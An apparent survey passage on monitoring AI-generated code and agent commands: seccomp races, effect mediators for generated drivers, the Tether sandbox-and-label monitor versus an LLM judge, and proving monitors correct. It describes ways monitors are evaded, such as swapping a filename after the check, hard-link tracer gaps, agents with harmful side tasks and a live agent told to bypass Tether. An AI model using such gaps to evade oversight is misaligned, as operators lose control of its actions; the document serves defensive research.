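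1. One thread of the generated program asks to open `/thumbs/42.jpg`, and the kernel suspends that thread.
2. The supervisor reads the name and approves it.
3. A second thread replaces the name in memory with `/keys/site.pem`.
4. The supervisor tells the kernel to continue. The kernel reads the name from memory and opens the key file.

This is a double fetch like those that compilers introduce, except that the two reads happen in different programs. Security researchers call it a time-of-check to time-of-use race. The Linux manual's *seccomp_unotify(2)* warns that the facility "can not be used to implement a security policy". A supervisor should let a call continue only if the kernel or another mechanism would still block it if its arguments were changed to harmful ones. Hu and colleagues avoid this method for the same reason and let their generated driver communicate with the outside only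 through the mediator.

The supervisor can avoid the race by never continuing the call. It copies the file name into its own memory, checks the copy, opens the file itself and gives the program a handle to it. The program can then change the original name without affecting which file it receives. Another process could still use a link to redirect a directory between the check and the opening, so the supervisor should use a single kernel operation, which Linux supports, to resolve and open the name without leaving `/thumbs`.

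The Linux manual describes two other ways a supervisor can fail. A signal, the operating system's way of interrupting a program, may cancel the suspended call. If the program then reuses the memory that held the file name, the supervisor reads meaningless bytes. After reading the name, the supervisor therefore has to confirm that the call is still waiting before it uses the name. The program may also be able to bypass the supervisor by installing a filter whose decision takes priority over the notification. The original filter has to forbid this.

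The race can also occur in SFI. If a program with several threads passes the trusted runtime a pointer to a file name, another thread may change the name after the check. The runtime has to copy the name before checking it and then use only the copy.

### User-space kernels and microVMs

The host kernel still carries out every call that a system-call filter allows, so a bug in the kernel's code for one of those calls may give the program control of the machine. A user-space kernel such as Google's gVisor reduces this risk. gVisor is an ordinary process that implements much of Linux's system-call interface. It does most of the work of the generated program's system calls itself, using a much smaller set of calls to the host kernel. It handles file names and other arguments in full, so it can enforce rules about particular files. The operator has to trust gVisor and the parts of the host kernel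 that it uses.

A microVM is a small virtual machine with its own kernel and only a few simulated devices, such as a disk and a network card. Amazon's Firecracker is one example. The processor's virtualisation features keep the machine's memory separate from the host's. If the generated program takes over the kernel inside, it must still break through the simulated devices or the software that runs the virtual machine to reach the host.

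A monitor outside the virtual machine can observe blocks of data going to the disk and packets going to the network. It does not receive file names, which are difficult to work out from the blocks. Hu and colleagues note that the same block writes could create, remove or rename a directory. Moving the monitor into the virtual machine gives it the file names but exposes it to a program that has taken over the kernel there. For check C, the website can avoid the problem by attaching a disk that contains only thumbnails, so no file name can lead to anything else on the host.

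### Choosing a position

The website can run the three checks in different places. A good arrangement is to compile the thumbnail function to WebAssembly with check A inside it, perform check C in the trusted runtime on each request to save a file, and run check B on the finished thumbnail in a separate process. If a bug lets the function disable check A, the function can corrupt its own thumbnail, but checks B and C still work. Running everything inside a microVM adds protection in case the WebAssembly compiler or runtime fails.

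| Position of the monitor | What it can observe | What the program could corrupt | What the operator has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the program | any instruction; in typed languages, also named operations | the monitor's state and code, unless guards cover every write and computed jump | the tool that inserts the checks, or a verifier of its output |
| Restricted interpreter, such as STELP | each statement and tool call | anything that a permitted function can reach | the interpreter, the monitor and all permitted functions |
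| Same process, outside an SFI or WebAssembly region | calls to the trusted runtime, including their arguments | all data in its own region | the runtime, the kernel, and either the compiler or a binary verifier |
| Same process, behind memory protection keys | calls to the monitor and blocked accesses | its own memory, and the monitor's if it can unlock the key | the processor, the kernel, and the checks on unlocking instructions and system calls |
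| Separate process | messages, finished files, and system calls that the kernel passes on | its own process and the messages it sends | the monitor and the kernel |
| Filter in the kernel | system-call numbers and direct arguments, but not file names | its own process, including data behind pointers | the kernel and the filter |
| User-space kernel | system calls with all their arguments | its own process | the user-space kernel and the host calls it uses |
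| Below the kernel, around a microVM | disk blocks and network packets | everything in the virtual machine, including its kernel | the virtual machine software, the host's kernel and the processor |

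## Monitors that control effects instead of trusting code

In most arrangements described so far, the generated program starts an action and the monitor has to intercept it. Hu and colleagues propose giving the program no means of acting. The program only plans effects and requests each one from the trusted mediator, which performs it only if the specification would have produced it.

The running example is a device driver, the program through which the kernel operates a disk, a network card or other hardware. Generating drivers is attractive because each device and workload benefits from different tuning, and a generator can redo the tuning for every machine. Drivers are also dangerous, because if one overwrites the wrong data on a disk, the old data cannot be recovered.

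### Why the decision belongs at the effect

Suppose the photo website accepts a generated disk driver only if it comes with a proof that it follows its specification. After that, the driver operates the disk directly. This keeps the photographs safe only under four conditions:

- The generator supplies a proof that a tool can check each time it rewrites the driver.
- The model of the kernel and the hardware on which the proof relies is complete and correct.
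- The tools that turn the proved program into machine code make no mistakes.
- The machine code that runs is the code that the proof is about.

Hu and colleagues argue that these conditions do not hold with an untrusted generator and real hardware. A hostile generator cannot be relied on to prove anything. No model of a real device is complete, few compilers are verified, and developers who regenerate machine code rarely tie it to a proof. If a condition fails, the driver performs the harmful write without warning.

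The missing proof is the least serious of these four points. A loader that requires proofs, like the kernel in proof-carrying code, refuses a driver without one, so the website loses the driver but not its data. The Wasmtime bug is more serious because it turned a valid WebAssembly program into machine code that could reach outside its memory region.

Checking a disk write after it happens is too late, and tests before release may never trigger the fault. Hu and colleagues therefore conclude that trusted code should decide whether to allow each of the driver's commands before the disk receives it, and that the driver should have no other route to the disk.

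The mediator also removes the need for a new proof each time the generator rewrites the driver. The mediator's rules come from the specification, so a new version of the driver gets no additional permissions.

Hu and colleagues concede that software verified all the way down to a trusted model of the machine needs no mediator, and claim only that generated drivers rarely meet this standard. Language models are getting better at writing proofs, which makes verification easier, but this does not make the hardware model more complete. Verification is still useful alongside a mediator, because the mediator will refuse fewer proposals from a driver that is usually right.

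They also do not claim that the trusted computing base gets smaller. The mediator has its own code, its own record of the disk's state, a compiler for its specification, and adapters that translate approved commands into the signals the hardware expects. A mistake in an adapter could cause the same irreversible write that the mediator is there to prevent. The mediator therefore depends on assumptions too, but it requires less information about the hardware than a prover, which needs a model of how the disk behaves. The mediator needs only a complete list of the results that the disk can report.

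Hu and colleagues had no implementation to measure, so they leave open how large the mediator would be relative to the driver it guards, how much delay it would add, and how often a driver's plan would be out of date by the time it arrived. They say that if the mediator had to grow along with the driver, its designers would have placed it at the wrong level.

### One disk write, step by step

A disk stores data in numbered blocks. Suppose the kernel sends the driver a request to write data from an area of memory called buffer B to eight blocks, 100 to 107. The driver turns this request into a command and puts it in a free slot of the disk's queue. The disk then fetches the data from memory by itself, using direct memory access (DMA).

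The specification requires the command's operation, first block, length and buffer to match the kernel's request, and lets the driver choose only the slot. It also lists the three possible results of a write: success, an error that leaves the disk unchanged, or a partial write of some stated length.

The protocol has five steps.

1. **Dispatch.** The mediator passes the kernel's request to the driver and keeps its own copy.
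2. **Observe.** The driver asks for the facts that the specification lets it see, such as which slots are free. The mediator replies with these facts and a token that the driver cannot forge. The token is tied to this request and to the version of the facts that the driver received, and it expires after a time.
3. **Propose.** The driver sends back a command and the token. It does not say what result the command will have.
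4. **Validate.** The mediator takes a lock, so that no other proposal can change the state during the check. It rejects a token that the driver has already used, that has expired, that a later observation has replaced, or whose facts have changed. It then compares the command with its own copy of the request and confirms that the slot is free. The token is used up even if the mediator rejects the proposal.
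5. **Commit.** The mediator sends the command to the disk through its own trusted code and reads the result. It looks up what that result means in the specification, records it, and reports to the kernel.

In the earlier example, the kernel requested block 100 but the driver proposed block 200. The full command looks like this.

| Part of the command | Kernel's request | Driver's proposal | Rule |
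|---|---|---|---|
| operation | write | write | must match |
| first block | 100 | 200 | must match |
| length | 8 blocks | 8 blocks | must match |
| source of the data | buffer B | buffer B | must match |
| queue slot | none given | a free slot | any free slot |

The mediator rejects the proposal before the disk learns of it, so the contents of blocks 200 to 207 survive.

Two other protections would let this command through. An IOMMU, a hardware unit that limits which parts of memory a device may reach by DMA, would allow it because the disk is permitted to read from buffer B. The IOMMU never receives the block number. A device-safety monitor, which checks each command against rules about what is safe for the device, does receive it. But 200 is a legal block, and the monitor doesn't have the kernel's request to compare it with. Testing before release would also miss the fault if no test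 used the block number that triggers it.

If the mediator works as intended, every sequence of effects it commits is the beginning of some trace that the specification allows. Hu and colleagues call this committed-trace safety. Because it is a safety property, a driver that proposes nothing does not violate it, so the operator needs a deadline or a spare driver for that case. The guarantee also does not cover mistakes in the specification, which the mediator will enforce, or information that leaks through timing. If an operation requires several effects, a failure may leave it half finished, because the mediator checks and commits each effect separately.

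The mediator protects more when the request determines more of each effect. A request leaves a disk driver almost no freedom, but it leaves the thumbnail function a great deal. A mediator could take the file name and the size of 150 by 100 from the customer's request, but it would have to leave all 15,000 pixels to the function, so the grey rectangle would still pass.

### Six conditions for mediation

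A mediator cannot guard every kind of effect. Hu and colleagues give six conditions for mediation, which they call the mediability envelope. The first three depend on the interface at which the mediator receives effects. In their example of how these three can fail, the mediator sits below a generated file system, the software that turns files and directories into disk blocks. The mediator receives only block writes, but the specification is about files and directories, for example "create this directory if the user has permission".

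*Legibility* means that a single effect shows which operation it belongs to. Disk commands are legible because each is marked as a read or a write, but a file system's block writes are not. A change to a block of directory entries may come from creating, deleting or renaming a directory, or from corruption.

*Spec-input observability* means that the mediator can observe everything the specification's result depends on. For example, whether a directory may be created depends on the user's identity. The original file system call includes that identity, but the block writes that follow do not, so a mediator that sees only the block writes cannot check permission.

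*Correlatability* means that the mediator can group effects into operations and put the operations in order. Each disk command is a complete operation, so the mediator has nothing to group. But if two users create files at the same time, the file system mixes their block writes, often within the same shared blocks, and no label shows which user each write belongs to. A lock can put the writes in order but cannot add the missing labels.

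The mediator could recover this information only by repeating the file system's work. It would have to read the directory blocks, track simultaneous operations, and handle recovery after a crash, which would make it about as complicated as the program it checks. Hu and colleagues advise putting the mediator at the interface in which the specification is written, and never below it. For a file system, that is the interface where programs ask to create, open and rename files. The mediator must then keep its own list of all files and a fingerprint of each file's contents, which takes far more memory than a driver's mediator needs. In return, a bug in the generated part can make a file unavailable but can't corrupt it unnoticed.

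The print shop from the payment example faces the same choice. A mediator can compare a payment request with the order if it receives "pay 12 dollars for order 17", but not if it receives encrypted network packets.

The other three conditions depend on how engineers build the system, and they can be met at any interface.

*Completeness* means that every change anyone outside can observe must go through the monitor (complete mediation). The usual danger is that the generated code can already make such changes without going through the monitor, for example by writing directly to shared memory.

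*Outcome enumerability* requires a closed list of possible results for each effect. If the disk returns a result that is not on the list, continuing would require guessing what happened, so Hu and colleagues say that the mediator should stop.

*Explicit durability* requires a separate effect for making data permanent. When a disk reports success, the data have reached the device, but a power cut may still destroy them. The driver should therefore propose a flush, which tells the disk to store the data permanently, and the mediator can check that the disk confirmed it. If permanence depends on the order in which blocks are written, the mediator must determine that order and its consequences.

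### Driver monitors before generated code

A working system of this general kind has existed since 2008. In *Device Driver Safety Through a Reference Validation Mechanism*, Williams, Reynolds and colleagues moved drivers out of the kernel of Nexus, a research operating system, to protect against both faulty and malicious drivers. At the time, drivers made up over half the source code of many kernels and had up to seven times the bug rate of other kernel code. They often came from outside companies, and the kernel ran them with full privileges.

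In Nexus, the driver runs as an ordinary process without privileges. Before it can read or write a device's registers, or the memory that holds the device's commands, a trusted mechanism checks the access against a monitor for that device. The monitor comes from a device safety specification, which describes a state machine where each transition has a condition under which it is allowed and an update to the recorded state. These specifications resemble the security automata of Schneider, who was one of the Nexus researchers. If a driver attempts something that matches no transition, Nexus terminates the driver and resets the device. Hu and colleagues' mediator instead refuses only the one proposal and lets the driver try again.

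The specification can cover much more than memory. A device signals the processor by sending interrupts, and a driver that sets a device to interrupt constantly can leave the processor no time for anything else. Unlike an IOMMU, the monitor can limit how often interrupts arrive and how long the driver takes to handle each one, and it can refuse commands that would damage the hardware.

In one experiment, researchers randomly changed about one in every 16,384 of a network driver's operations to imitate unforeseen malicious drivers. With a monitor that allowed everything, the 31st run ruined the network card, and neither Linux nor Nexus could start it again. With the monitor enforcing the real specification, they completed 1,200 runs. They also wrote drivers to attack the kernel, and the monitor stopped all of them.

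These results make Hu and colleagues' proposal more plausible. The specifications were much shorter than the drivers, and Williams and colleagues estimated that an engineer with a working driver and the manufacturer's documentation could write one in one to five days. A monitor describes the device, so it also stays in place when somebody replaces the driver. Performance was acceptable for most uses, although in a video-streaming test the monitored drivers used about 2.5 times as much processor time as the same drivers inside the kernel.

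However, the 2008 monitors check an easier kind of rule. They keep a driver from harming the machine but not from doing its job badly. A malicious disk driver could still write to block 200 when the kernel asked for block 100. Williams and colleagues thought that protection against this belonged in the software above the driver, where the request was made. An application that stores a fingerprint of its data will detect that block 100 has not changed, but it cannot recover what was in block 200. Hu and colleagues therefore want the driver's write compared with the request before it is carried out.

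Hu and colleagues classify the available methods by when a check happens and what it determines. The table shows where some of the methods discussed so far fit in this classification.

| When the check happens | Is the effect permitted? | Is it the effect that the specification requires? |
|---|---|---|
| before the program runs | eBPF verifier | proof that the program meets its specification |
| when the program attempts the effect | software fault isolation, seccomp filters, the driver monitors of Williams and colleagues | the mediator of Hu and colleagues |

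### Running a command before deciding on it

Hu and colleagues' mediator works only with programs written to propose their effects, and much generated code is not written that way. An AI agent working at a terminal writes shell commands and Python scripts that open files and contact servers directly. A monitor often cannot tell what a command will do from its text, because a script may compute its file names while it runs. Running the command to find out may cause the damage the monitor is meant to prevent.

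*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Google DeepMind and others that runs each command in an environment where its effects are not yet real.

1. It starts the command on top of a disposable layer that covers the real file system.
2. It records the system calls that the command and its subprocesses make.
3. It sends all network traffic through a proxy, a program that holds each outgoing request until Tether has decided on it.
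4. It translates the record into a short list of actions, such as "copy file f to file g" or "upload file f to this server".
5. It checks each action against a policy and updates the labels that show how sensitive each file is.
6. If the policy allows every action, it applies the changes to the real files. Otherwise, it discards the layer.

The disposable layer builds on `try`, a tool that Lamprou, Zhu and colleagues describe in *Controlling Opaque-Component Effects with Semisolates and Try* (2026). `try` uses a Linux feature that stacks one directory on another. When a command run under `try` changes a file, the new version goes into the upper directory and the real file below stays as it was. When the command deletes a file, the upper directory gets a marker that hides the real one. The command reads the upper directory first, so it runs as if all its changes had taken place. In one of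 the paper's examples, a language model wrote a script to clean up the script's own directory, but the script deletes everything the user can delete if someone calls it from the wrong place. Under `try`, the user gets a list of the script's deletions and can refuse them.

The website could use such a layer for check B. The thumbnail function would write its file into the layer, and a separate process would measure the file. Only a thumbnail of the right size would reach `/thumbs`, so customers would never receive one of the wrong size.

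Lamprou and colleagues designed `try` to guard against accidents and say it is not meant to stop programs that deliberately get around it. Tether is meant to contain hostile agents, so it adds the tracing and the proxy, and it blocks some ways of moving data that its tracer cannot follow. Tether's trusted computing base includes the kernel, the layer, the tracer, the proxy, and the code that translates system calls into actions.

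A monitor that holds effects back in this way resembles an edit automaton, which gets stuck if the program needs an answer before it can continue. The layer solves this problem for files, because the program can read its own uncommitted changes, but nothing can substitute for a reply from a distant server. Tether therefore decides on each network request when it arrives, using the actions seen so far. If the same command breaks the policy later, Tether can discard its file changes, but it cannot recall a request that the proxy has already forwarded, which makes the request an irreversible effect in Hu and colleagues' sense.

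### How labels distinguish two identical commands

Sistla and colleagues illustrate the policy with an agent that has access to a company's inventory, `servers.csv`. The agent may read the inventory and may upload status reports to an outside site, but the inventory itself must stay private. The agent issues three commands:

| Command | Label of `report.txt` beforehand | Tether's decision | Label of `report.txt` afterwards |
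|---|---|---|---|
| upload `report.txt` | Public | allow | Public |
| copy `servers.csv` over `report.txt` | Public | allow | Sensitive |
| upload `report.txt` | Sensitive | deny | Sensitive |

The first and third commands have the same text, so a rule applied to one command at a time must allow both or refuse both. Tether can distinguish them because the copy changed the label.

The labels follow a few simple rules. Let σ(f) be the label of file f, and let T be the highest label of anything the agent has read so far. For two labels a and b, a ⊔ b means the higher of the two. The main rules, slightly simplified, are these:

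| Action | What changes |
|---|---|
| the agent reads f | T becomes T ⊔ σ(f) |
| the agent writes to f | σ(f) becomes σ(f) ⊔ T |
| a command copies f to g | σ(g) becomes σ(f) |
| a command uploads f | nothing, but the policy first checks T and σ(f) |

Copying a file does not change T, because the contents go from one file to another without the agent reading them. The agent can therefore still upload other public files. Tether counts a command that prints a file to the screen as reading, because the output goes back to the agent.

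Because copying a file also copies its label, one rule covers any number of copies in a row. Sistla and colleagues compare this with monitors that log past events but don't use labels. Such a monitor needs one pattern for a file copied directly from the inventory, another for a copy of that copy, and so on. It could instead forbid uploading any file written after the agent opened the inventory, but this would also block a harmless report copied from a public template.

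System calls don't contain all the information needed to assign labels. A call that writes to a file gives the file and the bytes, but not where the bytes came from, so in Hu and colleagues' terms a copy is not legible from a single effect. Tether therefore treats a write as a copy whenever the process has already read another file, even if the program ignored what it read. If the process has read several files, the new file gets the highest of their labels. This catches flows that a more exact guess might miss, but it also blocks some harmless commands, such as a text search through the whole disk, which opens every secret file.

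Unlike Hu and colleagues' mediator, Tether has no trusted request to compare an action with. It can keep the inventory from leaving the company, but it won't stop the agent from uploading the wrong public report, because that breaks no rule.

### Tether against a language model as judge

Sistla and colleagues tested Tether on recorded runs of AI agents doing tasks such as system administration or software engineering. In benign runs the agent did only its assigned task, while in adversarial runs it also pursued a harmful side task. They compared Tether with Auto Mode, a feature of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code in which a language model, here Claude Sonnet 5, judges each command before it runs. They tested Auto Mode once with its normal rules and once with Tether's policy written into its instructions.

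| Monitor | Adversarial runs blocked | Benign runs stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 344 of 344 (100%) | 74 of 1,590 (4.7%) |
| Auto Mode, normal rules | 315 of 344 (91.6%) | 155 of 1,590 (9.7%) |
| Auto Mode, given Tether's policy | 307 of 344 (89.2%) | 55 of 1,590 (3.5%) |

Tether blocked every adversarial run, but Auto Mode with Tether's policy stopped fewer benign ones. These totals combine two benchmarks with very different results. On MonitoringBenchHonest, which covers system administration, Auto Mode with its normal rules stopped 35.3 percent of benign runs, while Tether stopped 2.3 percent. On LinuxArena, a set of simulated production systems, Auto Mode with its normal rules stopped 5.7 percent and Tether 5.0 percent. Auto Mode with Tether's policy stopped 1.7 percent there but missed 2 of the 145 adversarial runs.

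The judge's main weakness was that it read commands but did not observe their effects. Neither version of Auto Mode detected harmful actions inside scripts when the command line did not show what the script would do. The version with the policy also applied it inconsistently, sometimes allowing requests to servers not on the permitted list. Its verdict on the same run could change from one attempt to the next.

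Most of Tether's 74 false alarms followed from its policy. In 50 of them, the agent edited a protected system file that its task had not mentioned, often while installing software, and in 7 it contacted a server that the task had not declared. An operator might want to know about these, and Sistla and colleagues suggest that Tether could ask the user before refusing. The other 17 came from commands, like the text search, that opened secret files they apparently did not need.

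Even a low false-alarm rate can be a nuisance if real attacks are rare. If 10 of every 10,000 runs were adversarial, then at the measured rates Tether would stop those 10 and about 465 harmless ones, so about 98 percent of its alarms would be false.

### Which runs the results cover

The perfect score applies only to selected runs. Sistla and colleagues replayed the recorded commands in copies of the original environments. They excluded runs that needed outside services they could not imitate or that they could not replay to the end. From the rest, they kept only those in which every action ran in the foreground and Tether could record it and interpret it under its rules. This left 417 runs from MonitoringBenchHonest and 1,517 from LinuxArena. Each of the 199 adversarial runs from MonitoringBenchHonest involves one of only four side tasks, so these runs are less varied than a reader might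 expect from their number.

The researchers had also refined the policy's rules, with a language model's help, by trying them on traces from these benchmarks. They used the same rules for every run and set the labels for each task from the description of its legitimate part, without using the harmful side task. The results therefore show that a single policy can separate these runs, but a policy written for an unfamiliar system would probably do worse at first.

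Tether cannot catch some harmful actions. An agent with permission to edit a source file can put a harmful change in it without violating any label, so catching the change requires judging the content. Sistla and colleagues report that such cases make up 28.2 percent of the runs in MonitoringBenchHonest and 22.1 percent in LinuxArena. They suggest adding a language model as a classifier, but the guarantee would then be only as good as the classifier.

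Tether also cannot follow data through a database, or through a process that keeps running after its command has finished. A stricter policy that refuses both could intercept another 36.3 percent of the runs in MonitoringBenchHonest and 71.5 percent in LinuxArena, though it is not clear whether these percentages refer to all runs or only to those left out of the main test. The policy would intercept these runs whether or not they were harmful, so it would stop much of the ordinary work on a website that keeps its orders in a database.

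A recorded agent cannot react when a monitor blocks it, so the researchers also told a live agent, running Gemini 3.8 Flash, to get past Tether in ten small tasks. Counting only actions within Tether's scope, the agent succeeded 40 percent of the time against an early version and never against the third, after the researchers had repaired the gaps it found. They also fuzzed the tracer with generated commands and proved in Lean that the policy satisfies seven stated guarantees, although the proofs assume that the tracer reports every action correctly.

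## How to know that the monitor is correct

An operator can rely on a monitor only if the specification forbids what the operator wants forbidden, the monitor's code implements that specification, and the events that reach the monitor match what the program did. Each of these conditions needs its own evidence. For example, Check B could accept a sideways thumbnail because someone wrote the rule as 100 by 150, because the code compares the width with itself, or because it measures an old file. Engineers use "validation" to mean checking the specification for mistakes and "verification" to mean checking the code for them.

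### Whether the specification is the right one

No tool can prove that a specification matches what somebody intended, because the intention is not written down anywhere else. *The Specification Spectrum*, an essay on AI-written code, argues that a complete formal specification of a real application is often longer and harder to write than the application. Even short specifications leave gaps. The essay's example property for a sorting function requires each element of the result to be no larger than the next, so a function that always returned an empty list would pass.

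An engineer can prove that a long specification implies a few short statements that are easier to judge. Sistla and colleagues did this for Tether, the monitor that runs an agent's commands on a disposable layer before deciding on them. Tether's policy has 24 rules, which label each piece of data for secrecy (Public, Internal, Sensitive or Secret) and trust (Trusted or Untrusted). The researchers proved seven invariants, which are statements that hold in every run the policy allows.

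| Invariant | What it guarantees |
|---|---|
| No secret access | An agent that starts without Secret data never receives any. |
| No tainted escalation | An agent that has read Sensitive, Secret or Untrusted data cannot gain administrator rights. |
| System integrity | The agent cannot create, change or delete protected system files, apart from listed exemptions. |
| No tainted protected edits | After reading such data, the agent keeps only the exemption for cache files. |
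| No exfiltration | Secret data stays local, and Sensitive data goes only to local hosts or the application's own services. |
| Host blocklist | The agent sends nothing to a blocked host. |
| Host allowlist | If the task lists permitted hosts, the agent contacts only those, local hosts and the application's services. |

The main step in proving "no secret access" is an induction on the number of actions. Let T again be the highest label of anything the agent has read. We assume that T is at most Sensitive at the start. Of the 11 kinds of action in Tether's model, only reading a file and receiving data from the network can raise T, and the policy forbids each when the data are Secret. An allowed action therefore never gives the agent data labelled above Sensitive, so T stays at most Sensitive however long the run is. The full proof must also show that Secret data cannot lose their label, for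 example through a chain of copies.

A language model drafts the proofs, and the proof assistant Lean checks them. If an invariant is false, the model instead looks for a sequence of allowed actions that leads to the forbidden state, and Lean checks that counterexample too.

The invariants depend on labels and lists that somebody has to supply. A file that matches no labelling rule is Public and Trusted by default, so if nobody lists the website's encryption key, the policy lets the agent upload it. The default rules label `/etc/shadow`, the file where Linux keeps scrambled passwords, as only Internal. The exfiltration invariant covers Secret and Sensitive data, and the rules let Internal data go to any declared host that is not blocked. By default the blocklist is empty and the list of declared hosts matches every host, so the two invariants about hosts restrict nothing until the operator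 fills in the lists.

A policy that refuses everything would satisfy the seven invariants, as it would any safety property, so Sistla and colleagues also tested each draft on recorded harmless runs.

### From a stream specification to C code

Copilot is a language for writing monitors, used at NASA on experimental drones and rovers. An engineer describes a monitor using streams, which are endless sequences of values such as sensor readings, and Copilot's compiler translates the description into C. The compiler accepts only monitors that use a fixed number of past values, so the C program needs a fixed amount of memory. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (Scott, Perez and colleagues, 2025) presents CopilotVerifier, a tool that proves that the C code behaves like the description, using a separate proof for each compilation (a method called translation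 validation).

Their running example is a thermostat. It averages the last five temperatures, calls `heaton` if the average is below 18 degrees, and calls `heatoff` if it is above 21. The stream begins with five values of 19.5, so that there is something to average at the start. The C code, slightly shortened, is this:

```c
static float  s0[5] = {19.5, 19.5, 19.5, 19.5, 19.5};
static size_t idx = 0;

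float get(size_t i) { return s0[(idx + i) % 5]; }

void step(void) {
    float avg = (get(0) + get(1) + get(2) + get(3) + get(4)) / 5;
    if (avg < 18) heaton(avg);
    if (avg > 21) heatoff(avg);
    s0[idx] = temperature * 0.5882353 - 50;   /* sensor byte to degrees */
    idx = (idx + 1) % 5;
}
```

The array `s0` is a ring buffer, so each new value replaces the oldest one. If the sensor delivers the bytes 150 and 95 (38.2 and 5.9 degrees), the first three calls of `step` go as follows.

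| Call | Five values, oldest first | Average | Action | Value stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.5, 19.5, 19.5, 19.5, 19.5 | 19.5 | none | 38.2, in slot 0 |
| 2 | 19.5, 19.5, 19.5, 19.5, 38.2 | 23.2 | `heatoff` | 5.9, in slot 1 |
| 3 | 19.5, 19.5, 19.5, 38.2, 5.9 | 20.5 | none | the next reading, in slot 2 |

To show that the two versions agree on every input, CopilotVerifier treats each as a transition system, a set of states with labelled steps between them. Here the labels record which of the two functions the step calls. A bisimulation is a relation between the states of two such systems that satisfies two conditions whenever it relates a stream state s to a C state c:

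- if s can go to s′ by a step labelled α, then c can go to some c′ by a step labelled α, and the relation holds between s′ and c′;
- if c can go to c′ by a step labelled α, then s can go to some s′ by a step labelled α, and the relation holds between s′ and c′.

If a bisimulation relates the two starting states, no observer can ever tell the systems apart by their labels. A monitor needs both conditions of a bisimulation, because with only the second, a C program that never took a step, and so never raised an alarm, would count as correct.

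For the thermostat, the relation holds at time n if stream element n + i equals `s0[(idx + i) % 5]` for each i from 0 to 4. CopilotVerifier first checks the starting states, where all five pairs are 19.5. It then uses five symbols for arbitrary temperatures, assumes the relation, and runs one step of each version. Four of the five equalities needed afterwards concern values that the relation already covered. The fifth requires stream element n + 5, the new reading, to equal the slot that `step` has just overwritten. It holds because both versions calculate the reading from the same sensor byte with the same formula. Because the symbols stand for any temperatures, this check of a single step covers every later step.

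An SMT solver checks 5 goals for the starting states and 44 for the step. Of those 44, 10 concern stored values, 30 concern array indexes that must stay in range, and 4 concern the calls to `heaton` and `heatoff` and their arguments. The tool also checks for undefined behaviour. For example, if a monitor adds 42 to a signed 32-bit integer x, the solver must show that x is below 2³¹ − 42. If it cannot, the proof fails unless the engineer states a limit on x as an assumption or chooses a setting that only requires both versions to fail on the same inputs.

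Scott and colleagues built the tool in just under a year from existing parts, and it found bugs in Copilot's compiler. Some made the C code access memory unsafely. Another made the C version of `signum`, which returns the sign of a number, give 1 for zero, where Copilot's definition gives 0. The tool has since verified monitors that flew on drones at NASA's Langley Research Center and warned of dangerous mode changes, such as a switch to autopilot without a GPS signal. The proof was only part of the team's case for flying the monitors. They also ran randomised tests to show that the monitors would not crash or use too much time or memory.

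The proof's limits matter more if an untrusted generator writes the surrounding program. The proof assumes that `heaton` and `heatoff` do not change the monitor's memory, so the generator should not write those functions unless something isolates `s0` from them. It also covers only the code that the Clang compiler produces with optimisation off, because optimisation can replace a one-element array with a single variable, and the tool then cannot match the two versions. Anyone who ships an optimised build has to trust Clang's optimiser or inspect the binary.

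By default, CopilotVerifier also does not interpret arithmetic on fractions. It checks only that both versions apply the same operations in the same order. This is sound, but the tool may reject a correct program if Clang computes a constant division at compile time and the stream version does not.

Tether avoids part of this problem because Lean is both a programming language and a proof assistant. The policy code that Sistla and colleagues proved properties of also runs as the monitor, so nobody has to translate it by hand. They still have to trust Lean's compiler and runtime. They suggest that a second implementation in a language such as Rust could be faster, with both versions run on the same inputs to find differences.

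### Whether the record of events is accurate

The proof covers only what the monitor does with its input. If the thermostat's probe comes loose and reports 20 degrees all day, neither function is ever called, and all 49 goals remain true.

Tether takes as input a list of actions, such as "copy file f to file g", that its tracer infers from system calls. Linux offers many ways to copy a file, such as running `cp`, passing the data through a chain of other commands, or having the kernel move the data without the program reading it. If the tracer misses one of these, the copy of a secret file keeps the label Public, and the policy allows an upload it should block.

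Sistla and colleagues look for such gaps by fuzzing, which means running a program on large numbers of generated inputs. Each test takes one flow of data and runs it in two forms:

1. The fuzzer generates a flow, such as inventory to temporary file to report, followed by an upload of the report.
2. It writes the flow directly as abstract actions (copy, copy, upload) and gives them to the policy, which refuses the upload.
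3. For each arrow in the flow, it picks a real mechanism at random. The first copy might go through three `cat` commands in a row and the second through a kernel transfer called `splice`.
4. It runs the resulting script under the tracer and gives the actions that the tracer reports to the same policy.
5. It compares the two verdicts and the labels at the end.

A difference in verdict points to a fault in the tracer, because both forms have the same flow and policy. The policy has to depend on the labels, since one that allowed every upload would give the same verdict both times and hide the fault. Together, the fuzzing and the attacks by a live agent exposed gaps in early versions, including missed hard links. A hard link is a second name for the same file, so an agent could have given a secret file a new name with a Public label and uploaded it under that name.

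The fuzzer tests only the mechanisms its designers included. Tether blocks some others, such as memory shared between processes. Encrypted web traffic is a separate gap, because in the experiments the proxy could decrypt it only for imitation servers. On a live system, it could therefore record which host a command contacted and which files the process had read, but not the contents of the request.

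### Specifications and monitors written by AI

Temporal logic, a common language for monitor specifications, adds operators such as G ("always") and W ("until", where the awaited event may never happen) to ordinary logic. Most engineers write requirements in plain English, and translating them into temporal logic by hand is slow and error-prone. *Watchdogs and Oracles* (Ferrando, 2025) describes work by Cohen and Peled in which a language model does the translation in a loop of prompts and checks.

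A wrong translation can look reasonable. Suppose the photo website requires that "the program must not save a thumbnail until the virus scan has finished". A model might offer either of these formulas:

- ¬save W scan
- G(upload → (¬save W scan))

The two formulas differ on the trace upload, scan, save, upload, save, in which the second photograph is saved without being scanned. The first formula accepts this trace because one scan satisfies it for the rest of the run, while the second rejects it. A tool can search for a short trace on which two candidate formulas differ and show it to an engineer, who will find five events easier to judge than a formula. Ferrando likewise holds that people must vet what the model writes and that the step from formula to monitor should stay formal. His vision paper reports no measurements, but other results support his caution, since models have translated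 plans into formal language poorly.

*Clover* reduces the human work by checking whether a program, its plain-language description and its formal annotations are consistent, and it treats consistency as a substitute for correctness. It accepted up to 87 percent of correct textbook-level examples. However, if one model wrote all three from the same misreading, they could agree and all be wrong.

*FlyCatcher* (2026) has a language model turn a Java program's existing tests into checks that run with the program. The tool rejects any check that has syntax errors or refers to methods the program does not have. It then runs validation tests with the check in place and repeats the process if the check fails. If those tests contain only correct behaviour, a check that never fires will also pass, so engineers should add runs that the check must reject.

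A model can also write the policy, and one helped write Tether's. It does not matter much who wrote the policy if Lean checks the proofs and people choose the invariants. If the model chose the invariants too, it could choose weak ones that are easy to satisfy, as models have done with specifications of ordinary programs.

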